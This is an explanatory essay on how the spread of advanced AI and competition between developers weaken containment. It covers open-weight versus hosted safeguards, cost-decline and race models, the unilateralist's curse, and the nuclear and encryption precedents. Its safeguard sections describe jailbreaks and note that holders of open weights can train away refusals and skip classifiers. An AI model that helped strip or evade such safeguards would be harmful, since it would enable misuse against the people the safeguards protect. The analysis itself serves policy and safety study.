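# Diffusion of advanced AI and the weakening of containment: how wider access and competition erode safety restrictions

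## What containment means and how the argument runs

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), containment means keeping a capability within a limited group and under enforceable limits. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developers to many others. Many writers expect diffusion to overcome containment. They argue that capable AI keeps reaching more people, that competition gives each developer a reason to loosen its own rules, and that restrictions that looked firm when a model was released weaken over time. Governments considering licensing AI models, and companies that decide who can use them, need to know whether this is right.

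AI researchers also use "containment" to mean confining a single AI system inside a computer. The usual technique is sandboxing, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world directly, such as by limiting its internet access. Either kind of containment can exist without the other. For example, a thousand laboratories could each keep a copy of the same dangerous model in a perfect sandbox. The argument about diffusion concerns who holds a capability and on what terms.

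### Weights, hosting and safeguards

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it carry out long tasks. The abilities of both depend on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can run and change the model.

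An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models open source, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. This hardly matters for containment, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model. A hosted model is one that users can reach only through servers controlled by its developer or another host. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is also closed. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, so a model can lose that status without changing.

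Safeguards are measures that limit what a model will do for a user. The four main kinds differ greatly in how well they work once the model's weights are public.

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines requests that its developer trained it to decline | They come with the copy, but its holder can train them away |
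| Classifiers | A separate model screens requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous | They work only where the person running the model chooses to use them |
| Monitoring | The developer searches usage for signs of abuse | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines |
| Account bans | The developer cuts off abusive users | A user with a private copy needs no account |

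The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. Refusal training stays in the model, but someone who has the weights can often reverse it easily. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, the models' safeguards barely interfered.

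The safeguards on hosted models also have weaknesses. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests. But the developer of a hosted model can fix a weakness for every user at once, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a fix and hope that people install it.

A developer can also publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer. Z.AI publishes weights itself, which makes the observation more credible because it counts against the company's own practice. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies. According to Bengio and colleagues,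 this stops many casual users, but a motivated user can find the model elsewhere.

Even then, some obstacles remain. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues think the danger at the frontier lies mostly with well-resourced actors. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less for anyone to unlock. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

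### How a capability gets out

Publishing a model's weights is the most direct route out of containment. Leaks and thefts have the same effect against the developer's will, and a thief has no reputation or licence to protect. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they also report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

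A capability can spread even when model weights stay secure. Training gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, so a latecomer can reach last year's level for less money. The core techniques for building AI systems are well known, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Latecomers can also take a shortcut called distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cheaply transfers part of the stronger model's ability and requires only a supply of its outputs.

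The remaining route is paid access, in which customers buy a model's answers and so use a capability without possessing it. It is the only route that a developer can close again. Some developers narrow it through vetted access, giving stronger or less restricted models only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. The usual measure of how fast capabilities spread is the capability lag, the time it takes for a level of ability first seen in a closed model to appear in an open-weight one.

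### The argument in four steps

Stripped down, the case for expecting containment to weaken looks like this:

1. Capabilities spread. What one developer can do now, many others will be able to do later.
2. Restrictions depend on control of access. Nobody can enforce limits on a model that other people run for themselves.
3. Competition makes restrictions costly to the developer that keeps them. Users whom it turns away, slows down or checks can go to a rival.
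4. Therefore restrictions weaken over time, unless something outside the market holds them up.

If premises 1 and 2 hold, containment can weaken even without premise 3. A developer that never relaxes its rules still binds only its own users, and once a comparable model is on the internet, anyone who dislikes those rules can switch to it. Özcan and colleagues describe this situation, in which one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes its equivalent after minimal evaluation. Premise 3 adds pressure inside the developer, because a company that sees its users leave has reason to question what its rules still achieve. The result is usually called a race to the bottom.

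The "something outside the market" in step 4 could be a law, a treaty or a physical shortage, for example of advanced chips. It would probably have to work across borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest because a model released in one country becomes available everywhere.

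Step 4 concerns restrictions and does not establish whether anyone is harmed. That depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If an attacker could have done as well with a search engine and a textbook, losing a restriction adds little risk. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that several releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but together add a great deal.

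### Collingridge, Bostrom and Suleyman

The oldest idea behind the argument is about timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018), because the technology is entrenched, meaning that other things now depend on it. *The Closing Window* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that the visible losses from restraint will grow as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to rely on AI systems. It suggests that restrictions should let people keep using the systems they already have.

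Collingridge's work also bears on premise 3. He counted competition between firms or states among the obstacles to control, because rivals who are all trying to perfect the same technology stop looking at alternatives. His remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, keep several options open and proceed in small steps. Publishing a frontier model's weights goes against this advice about as much as any decision could. The dilemma explains why control comes late and is harder by then, but it does not show that control must fail. Collingridge did not think it must, and he wrote at length about how to overcome the obstacles.

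In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how bad a failure of control could be. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features: states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means something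 at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. Secrecy would not last, because other physicists would make the same discovery and somebody would talk. Destruction would almost certainly follow, because if enough people have a capability, they will include the rare person who wants to use it for mass murder. This is the type of vulnerability that diffusion creates. Bostrom describes another type, in which a few powerful states hold the technology and have strong incentives to use it. Those incentives lead to harm even if the technology doesn't spread.

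Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He also sees value in delay. A dangerous technology may at first require rare equipment or skill, and screening the few people who have them can allow time to build defences before the technology becomes widely accessible. He thinks a general solution would require very intensive surveillance within states and strong governance above them. The "something outside the market" in step 4 could come to include measures this drastic.

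Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, gave the argument its best-known form in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. *From the Page* (2025), an extract from the book, defines containment broadly as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage, including before deployment. Suleyman argues that makers soon lose control of what they release because other people copy it, adapt it and use it in ways nobody planned. Another extract, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), says that every nation wants both to lead in the technology and to restrain it, but "advantage and control point in opposing directions". Suleyman says containment therefore looks impossible but must be made possible anyway, and he thinks regulation is essential but insufficient.

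The more useful part of Suleyman's case is a list of questions about what makes a technology containable, which treats containment as a matter of degree. On most of them, AI looks hard to contain because it has a very wide range of uses, consists more of software than of physical goods, and promises a large strategic advantage to whoever leads. The question about bottlenecks gives more reason for optimism in the near term, because advanced chips require materials, machines and knowledge whose supply is highly concentrated. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Coming Wave* criticizes the book for overstating the threat from AI and synthetic biology and for offering containment options that Suleyman himself admits are unrealistic.

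### The case on the other side

Many people regard diffusion as mostly good. Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims, let hospitals and firms keep their data on their own systems, and weaken the hold of a few rich companies, all of which Tse and colleagues count among the benefits. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Companies disagree, and each one's view fits its business. The same paper places Anthropic and OpenAI on the side of closed frontier models and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face on the side of openness.

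Others object to what enforcement would require. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that any attempt to stop AI from spreading "would face constant erosion", but they draw the opposite conclusion from it. They argue that governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable hosted ones, gaining lasting power over what people may build and publish in exchange for a delay of a few months. Narayanan adds in a set of slides that such a policy makes the eventual shock more sudden. Both would rather put the effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, take a middle position. They expect control over development and diffusion to become less feasible as developers multiply, and urge adaptation alongside such control.

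A different objection is that the leading developers may stay ahead. In AISI's tests, the most capable models have consistently been closed. If that continues, only a few actors will control the newest and most dangerous capabilities at any given time. Each capability will still spread eventually, but defenders can use the interval to prepare. Containment would then be a delay that developers renew with every generation of models. Whether the delay is long enough to be useful is an empirical question.

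### What evidence would settle it

The obvious evidence for premise 1 is the capability lag, measured separately for different abilities because a model can catch up in hacking and remain behind in biology. If the lag held steady at several years, the premise would be true but harmless for most purposes. Earlier technologies also provide evidence. Bostrom counts only nine states with nuclear weapons after more than seventy years, which shows that a technology can spread very slowly when it requires a scarce material.

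Premise 2 can be tested directly by giving skilled people an open-weight model and seeing whether its refusals survive. A training method that made refusals survive determined fine-tuning would refute much of the premise. Attacks on hosted models matter just as much, because if the safeguards on hosted models fail as often as those on open-weight models, control of access is necessary for enforcement but less effective than its defenders suppose.

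Premise 3 is the hardest to establish. A developer may drop a rule because of pressure from a rival or because it learned that the rule was pointless, and its announcement is not reliable evidence of which. The order of events can help settle the question, as can internal documents and any clause that ties the developer's rules to what its competitors do. However, Bengio and colleagues mention reputational, legal and commercial constraints that currently push frontier companies towards safe deployment, so the market itself may help keep restrictions in place.

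The conclusion is best tested by comparing restrictions backed by export controls or legal duties with those that rested only on a developer's promise. The argument would be wrong if neither kind weakened, and if both weakened at the same rate, that would suggest outside support had little effect.

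## What formal models say about spread and competition

Economists and philosophers have formally modeled the steps of the argument. The models show which assumptions are needed to conclude that containment will weaken, though they cannot prove that it will. Researchers have since tested several of these assumptions.

### Falling training costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat the spread of capabilities as a matter of cost. A developer spends i dollars on training. The chips of the day turn that money into a number of computing operations, which AI researchers call compute, and the algorithms of the day turn the compute into performance. With f_h for the hardware step and f_a for the algorithmic step, performance p is

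p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time as chips improve and researchers find better training methods. Training a program to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

As efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). Suppose a dangerous capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. The biggest spender reaches that level first. A mid-sized company follows when costs have fallen far enough, and eventually a hobbyist does too, but by then the biggest spender has moved on to capabilities that neither of them has.

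So capabilities can spread while the leaders stay ahead, which is why Pilz and colleagues recommend government oversight of the biggest spenders.

How long defenders have to prepare depends on how fast costs fall. If the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance halves every H months, a cost of C0 dollars shrinks to C0 × 2^(−t/H) after t months. The time it takes to fall from C0 to C1 is therefore

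t = H × log2(C0/C1)

A fall from $100 million to $10 million takes log2(10), or about 3.32, halvings. With a halving time H of eight months, that is about 27 months. Another 27 months brings the cost down to $1 million.

Under the same formula, a follower who waits for prices to drop never closes the gap. A company with $10 million can match today's $100 million model in 27 months, but by then $100 million buys what would have cost $1 billion at the start. If both budgets stay fixed, the follower stays 27 months behind. In practice, the leaders' budgets grow. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models has been rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the leader would be spending about $1.6 billion by the time the follower matched its $100 million model.

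### How fast costs fall now

The eight-month figure comes from older models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study, led by Anson Ho, of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The study found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. More recent estimates show a faster decline. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a single scale of ability and finds that the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is a tenfold fall a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

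MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, looked only at catch-up, meaning the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. This quantity matters most for diffusion.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Time from $100 million to $10 million |
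|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 28 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2.9 months | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months |

These times do not account for growth in chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI puts at 49 per cent a year since 2023. Growth at that rate would shorten the 28 months to 20 and the 12 months to 10.

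None of these numbers deserves much trust. Ho calls the evidence shoddy, and he accepts a critic's point that his 2024 study could have overstated the rate of growth by up to a factor of nine, because it assumed that every developer had equally good methods. Progress may not follow a smooth curve either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The gains from that switch were also much larger for big training runs than for small ones. Treating H as constant is therefore a simplification, and a developer with a small budget may get less out of a new method than a developer with a large one.

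### Why followers can catch up sooner

With a tenfold gap in budgets and H at 3.6 months, the formula predicts that followers will trail by a year. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Epoch AI measured an average lag of only four months for the best open-weight models in early 2026. The comparison is rough because a company's total spending covers more than one training run. Still, it suggests that followers have faster ways to catch up than waiting for training to get cheaper.

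Besides published weights, theft and paid access, Pilz and colleagues point to performance ceilings as a way for others to catch up with the leaders. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves them and developers end up with similar performance. A ceiling can also be practical, as when a model is already so good that further improvement makes no difference to the user. Ceilings would be worrying for containment if a harmful task had one and the leading models had reached it, because the leaders would lose their advantage on that task while the number of people who could do it kept growing.

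Other factors widen the gap. Leading developers hire many of the best researchers and have largely stopped publishing their methods, so efficiency gains don't reach everyone at once, as the basic model assumes they do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested that assumption on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, but those differences mattered mainly among smaller models. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance, and the compute behind the top model grew roughly 5,000-fold over the period. Meanwhile, the compute needed for the major developers' smallest model that could reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold.

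This is close to what Pilz and colleagues predicted: higher spending keeps the leaders ahead, while the cost of matching their earlier abilities falls quickly. In a rival model, from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), the leaders' advantage eventually shrinks. The paper compares a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a follower who never spends more than $1,000 on training. It measures performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. On the scaling law it uses, ten times as much compute removes only about 30 per cent of the loss that training can still remove. The leader therefore pulls away at first, but each further increase in compute improves its performance less, while cheaper compute keeps improving the follower's. With the paper's numbers, the gap peaks a little over three years after the follower's budget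 was enough for a state-of-the-art model. With an older scaling law, it peaks after about ten years.

Gundlach and colleagues find some support for convergence in market data, where models that are cheap to run have narrowed the gap with the best ones. But when they use model size as a proxy for training compute, the gap looks constant or even growing. They also acknowledge that their result may not hold for models that learn by trial and error rather than by imitating human text. Developers now rely heavily on that kind of training, so the case for convergence is weaker than it looks from the equations. Small differences in loss can also correspond to large differences in what a model can do over a long task.

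### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race centers on the gap between the leader and the next developer. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

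A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. Suppose the leader picks safety level s. The second team has two options:

- It can stay behind. The leader then succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team.
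- It can overtake. Since it starts Δ behind, it has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. It then wins and succeeds with that probability, so overtaking is worth almost s − Δ.

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking a challenge, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. With a gap of Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the gap halves to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. With a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

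The same team stays ahead and wins in all of these cases, but it takes fewer precautions just because its rival has come closer. Diffusion could weaken restraint in this way.

Adding more teams also raises the risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 83 per cent with two teams and 92 per cent with five.

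The effect depends, however, on how the capability spreads. Cheaper training helps the leader as well as the follower, so it can bring in new developers without narrowing the gap at the top. Publishing weights, stealing them or copying a model by distillation helps only the follower, which shrinks Δ. Under the formal model, these routes should therefore weaken the leader's precautions more than falling training costs do.

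Lower enmity raises safety. If e drops from 0.5 to 0.25 while the gap stays at 0.2, safety doubles to 0.8. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same equations to study a windfall clause, a promise by developers to share extreme profits. Such a clause would give the losers of the race a stake in the winner's success.

In the model, s represents precautions that slow development, whereas many containment restrictions limit what customers may do. Applying the model to them is still reasonable, because turning customers away is also a handicap in a race. But the model has a single decision and a single winner, while a real developer can loosen a usage rule and restore it a month later. The model also leaves out courts, regulators and customers.

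### When rivalry rewards caution

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) start from those omissions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. In most industries, companies have reasons to make safe products because buyers avoid dangerous ones, injured people sue, and regulators can step in. Competition can benefit a company known for reliability. The authors doubt that these incentives will be enough for AI, because customers often can't judge how safe a system is and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. They see a collective action problem, which companies can overcome if they trust one another to be careful and don't lose too much by being careful when others aren't.

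*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a reputational penalty in a formal model of a race. Developers share a market in proportion to their speed, and unsafe ones are faster, but with some probability the public finds them out and they earn nothing. An unsafe developer that moves 1.5 times as fast as its careful rival gets 60 per cent of the market, instead of the half it would get if it were careful too. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first, a chance of exposure above one in six wipes out that advantage. Fairly modest scrutiny can therefore make caution more profitable, provided that customers leave developers who are found to be unsafe.

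*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing also harms safety research, because researchers have less time to study systems at each level of capability before the next arrives. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They wrote it after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. They ask whether two profit-seeking firms would ever do this without a government forcing them.

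Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from a full stop to top speed. A safety threshold advances at a constant rate g, slower than top speed. When the more advanced firm is past the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can grow with the firm's distance past the threshold. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β.

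The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race. Permanent pacing cannot last if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), because either firm does better by racing. Unconditional racing is unstable if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. Both racing and pacing are stable between these two cutoffs, which are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

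In the middle range, which is the most relevant to premise 3, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races. This small loss is enough to keep the race going. The outcome in this range depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so competition does not make a race to the bottom inevitable.

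Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's newest AI system stays internal for some months, a firm that breaks the understanding can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. If the delay is long enough, pacing collapses across much of the middle range. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In their model, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, capabilities up to 0.5 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent with no information and 83 per cent with full information. The results differ because their race happens only once, so the leader can use information only to see how close its rival is. In a continuing race, each firm can also use it to catch the other cheating and respond. Real developers compete again with every generation of AI systems, so the newer model is probably the better guide on this point.

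Fudenberg and Koh's model is less reassuring about misuse. Its firms hold back because a disaster would destroy their own profits. If a criminal uses an AI system to rob a hospital, the developer may carry on much as before, so it has little reason to hold back unless the law or its customers penalize it. The model also has only two firms, while diffusion brings in more.

### What people do in a race game

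There is little direct evidence on how people behave under these incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game that resembles the formal races. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased a player's private risk of a setback, which applied if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of ending it.

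The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 60 per cent, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. But in an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, seeing the other player choose Unsafe nearly doubled a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round.

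The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely than players who were behind, but the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and it depended on what the player had done the round before. The participants were not running AI companies, and their unsafe choices endangered nobody else. The experiment modestly supports one specific form of premise 3, that people copy a rival's risk-taking. By the same logic, people should also copy a rival's restraint, and players did tend to switch back to Safe after the other player had been careful.

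### The unilateralist's curse

Restrictions can fail even if nobody is racing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of agents who all care only about the common good. Each can act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous discovery, and each estimates the value of doing so with random error. If the action is harmful, most will see that, but it will still happen if one agent is too optimistic and goes ahead. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and one landowner, who thought a few could do little harm, did.

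If each of N agents independently has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each developer able to build a certain dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance of releasing it. The chance that at least one does is 23 per cent with five developers and 64 per cent with 20.

Wider access increases N in this formula. As training gets cheaper, more developers can build the model, and P rises even if every newcomer is as careful as the first developer was. The leader's advantage does not reduce P, because the model in question is one the leader surpassed long ago. P also rises over time. If five developers each face an independent 5 per cent chance every year, P reaches 64 per cent in four years. The formula fits the publishing of weights unusually well, because a single release is enough to make them available to others.

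The calculation assumes that developers' errors are independent. If all the developers read the same safety tests and tend to make the same errors, adding more developers changes P little, and in the extreme case P stays at 5 per cent however many there are. Developers do share much of their evidence, so 64 per cent is better read as an upper limit for that value of p. But a company that profits from a release is likely to have a higher p than an altruist, which would raise P.

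Agents who understand the problem can also correct for it. They should consider why everyone else has held back, and demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, an agent in a group of four should act only if its estimate of the benefit is above zero by at least one standard deviation of its usual error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this the main objection, arguing that the curse affects people who ignore their own fallibility and isn't a general law of group action. That is fair, but the remedy requires each developer to know roughly how many others could act, which gets harder as the technology spreads.

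The critics also argue from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the past doesn't support their advice to defer to the group. Many good things happened because someone ignored the consensus. If most releases are beneficial, a rule that discourages acting alone will block many good ones for every disaster it prevents. The case for such a rule is therefore strongest where a mistake would be both severe and permanent.

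The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent. A single agent who wrongly thinks the plan harmful can then block it, as happens with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. An agreement among developers to slow down or withhold model weights has this weakness if it requires all of them to take part, and each new developer is one more that could refuse.

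## Earlier technologies that people tried to contain

Formal models can show when restraint should fail, but not how often it has failed. Governments and companies tried to contain several technologies before AI, with very different results. Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than people expected, while US controls on encryption delayed its use for about two decades and then failed.

### Nuclear weapons

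In an October 1960 debate with Richard Nixon, John F. Kennedy said that "10, 15, or 20 nations" might have a nuclear capacity by 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, 2003). By the end of 1964 there were five. As president, Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *Nuclear Futures*, Yusuf (2016) finds it paradoxical that experts have forecast the spread of nuclear weapons so badly after studying it more closely than most security questions.

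The difficulty of obtaining the necessary material has done much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades, but a bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes expensive plants that are hard to hide. Each additional bomb needs more of this material, which inspectors can count. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, member countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. These cases don't prove that the treaty stopped other countries, since a country that wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out. Declassified US estimates published by the National Security Archive (2005) concluded that such agreements could restrain a nuclear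 program but could not stop a determined government from starting one.

Many governments were not that determined to get nuclear weapons. In a talk reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, former US Air Force secretary Thomas Reed said that Sweden and Switzerland dropped their programs early because of the cost, and that Argentina and Brazil gave theirs up once the Cold War ended. He credited diplomacy, deals, economics and occasionally conflict with keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries down. This limited demand weakens the comparison with AI, because a bomb is of little use to a country without a serious enemy, whereas almost any company can use a capable model.

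Nuclear technology also spread despite efforts to contain it. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch supplier to the enrichment company Urenco, took designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. He used them to help Pakistan build its bomb, and his network went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea until investigators exposed it in 2003 and 2004. Centrifuge plants are smaller and easier to hide than older enrichment plants, so the spread of the designs made enriched uranium easier to produce, but buyers still had to build and run the machines. Libya gave up its weapons program in December 2003, when it was still far from having a bomb. Of the three buyers, only North Korea now has nuclear weapons, and it made its first bomb from plutonium, which doesn't require centrifuges.

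### Cryptography

Cryptography scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. It was almost entirely a military technology until the 1970s, when IBM and a few academics brought it into the open. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) calls the US government's attempt to control this research a "dramatic failure". The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on publication but got a recommendation under which authors could voluntarily send it their papers.

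Controls on products worked much better. US law classed encryption as a munition, so an exporter needed a licence for each customer, and getting one could take months. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a stronger version for the home market cost extra and would have shown foreign customers that theirs was weaker, so companies often sold weak encryption everywhere. Diffie and Landau argue that the export rules therefore held back strong encryption inside the United States as well.

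Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1992 the US government agreed to fast export approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits, which gives about a trillion possibilities. A personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. A 56-bit key, the length in the US standard since 1977, would have taken the same computer 2^16, or about 65,000, times as long, which is more than 5,000 years.

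In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann (2001) recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he asked for one of the first internet postings to be labeled "US only", but the program spread around the world anyway. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case, as his lawyer announced in *News Release* (Dubois, 1996). Zimmermann (2021) believes that the investigation made PGP more popular. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it. Diffie and Landau interpret this as the government accepting that the constitutional right to free speech protected the book.

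The controls lasted almost nine years after PGP's release. During that time the government tried a new standard with a built-in way for officials to read messages, but few people adopted it. Foreign computer companies, which were not bound by the American rules, were happy to serve customers who wanted better security. As online commerce grew, American companies pressed the government harder to change the rules, and on 14 January 2000 it loosened them substantially. Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser rules, so their emphasis on lost sales deserves some caution. But if they are right, commercial rivalry did more than the leak to end the restriction, which supports premise 3.

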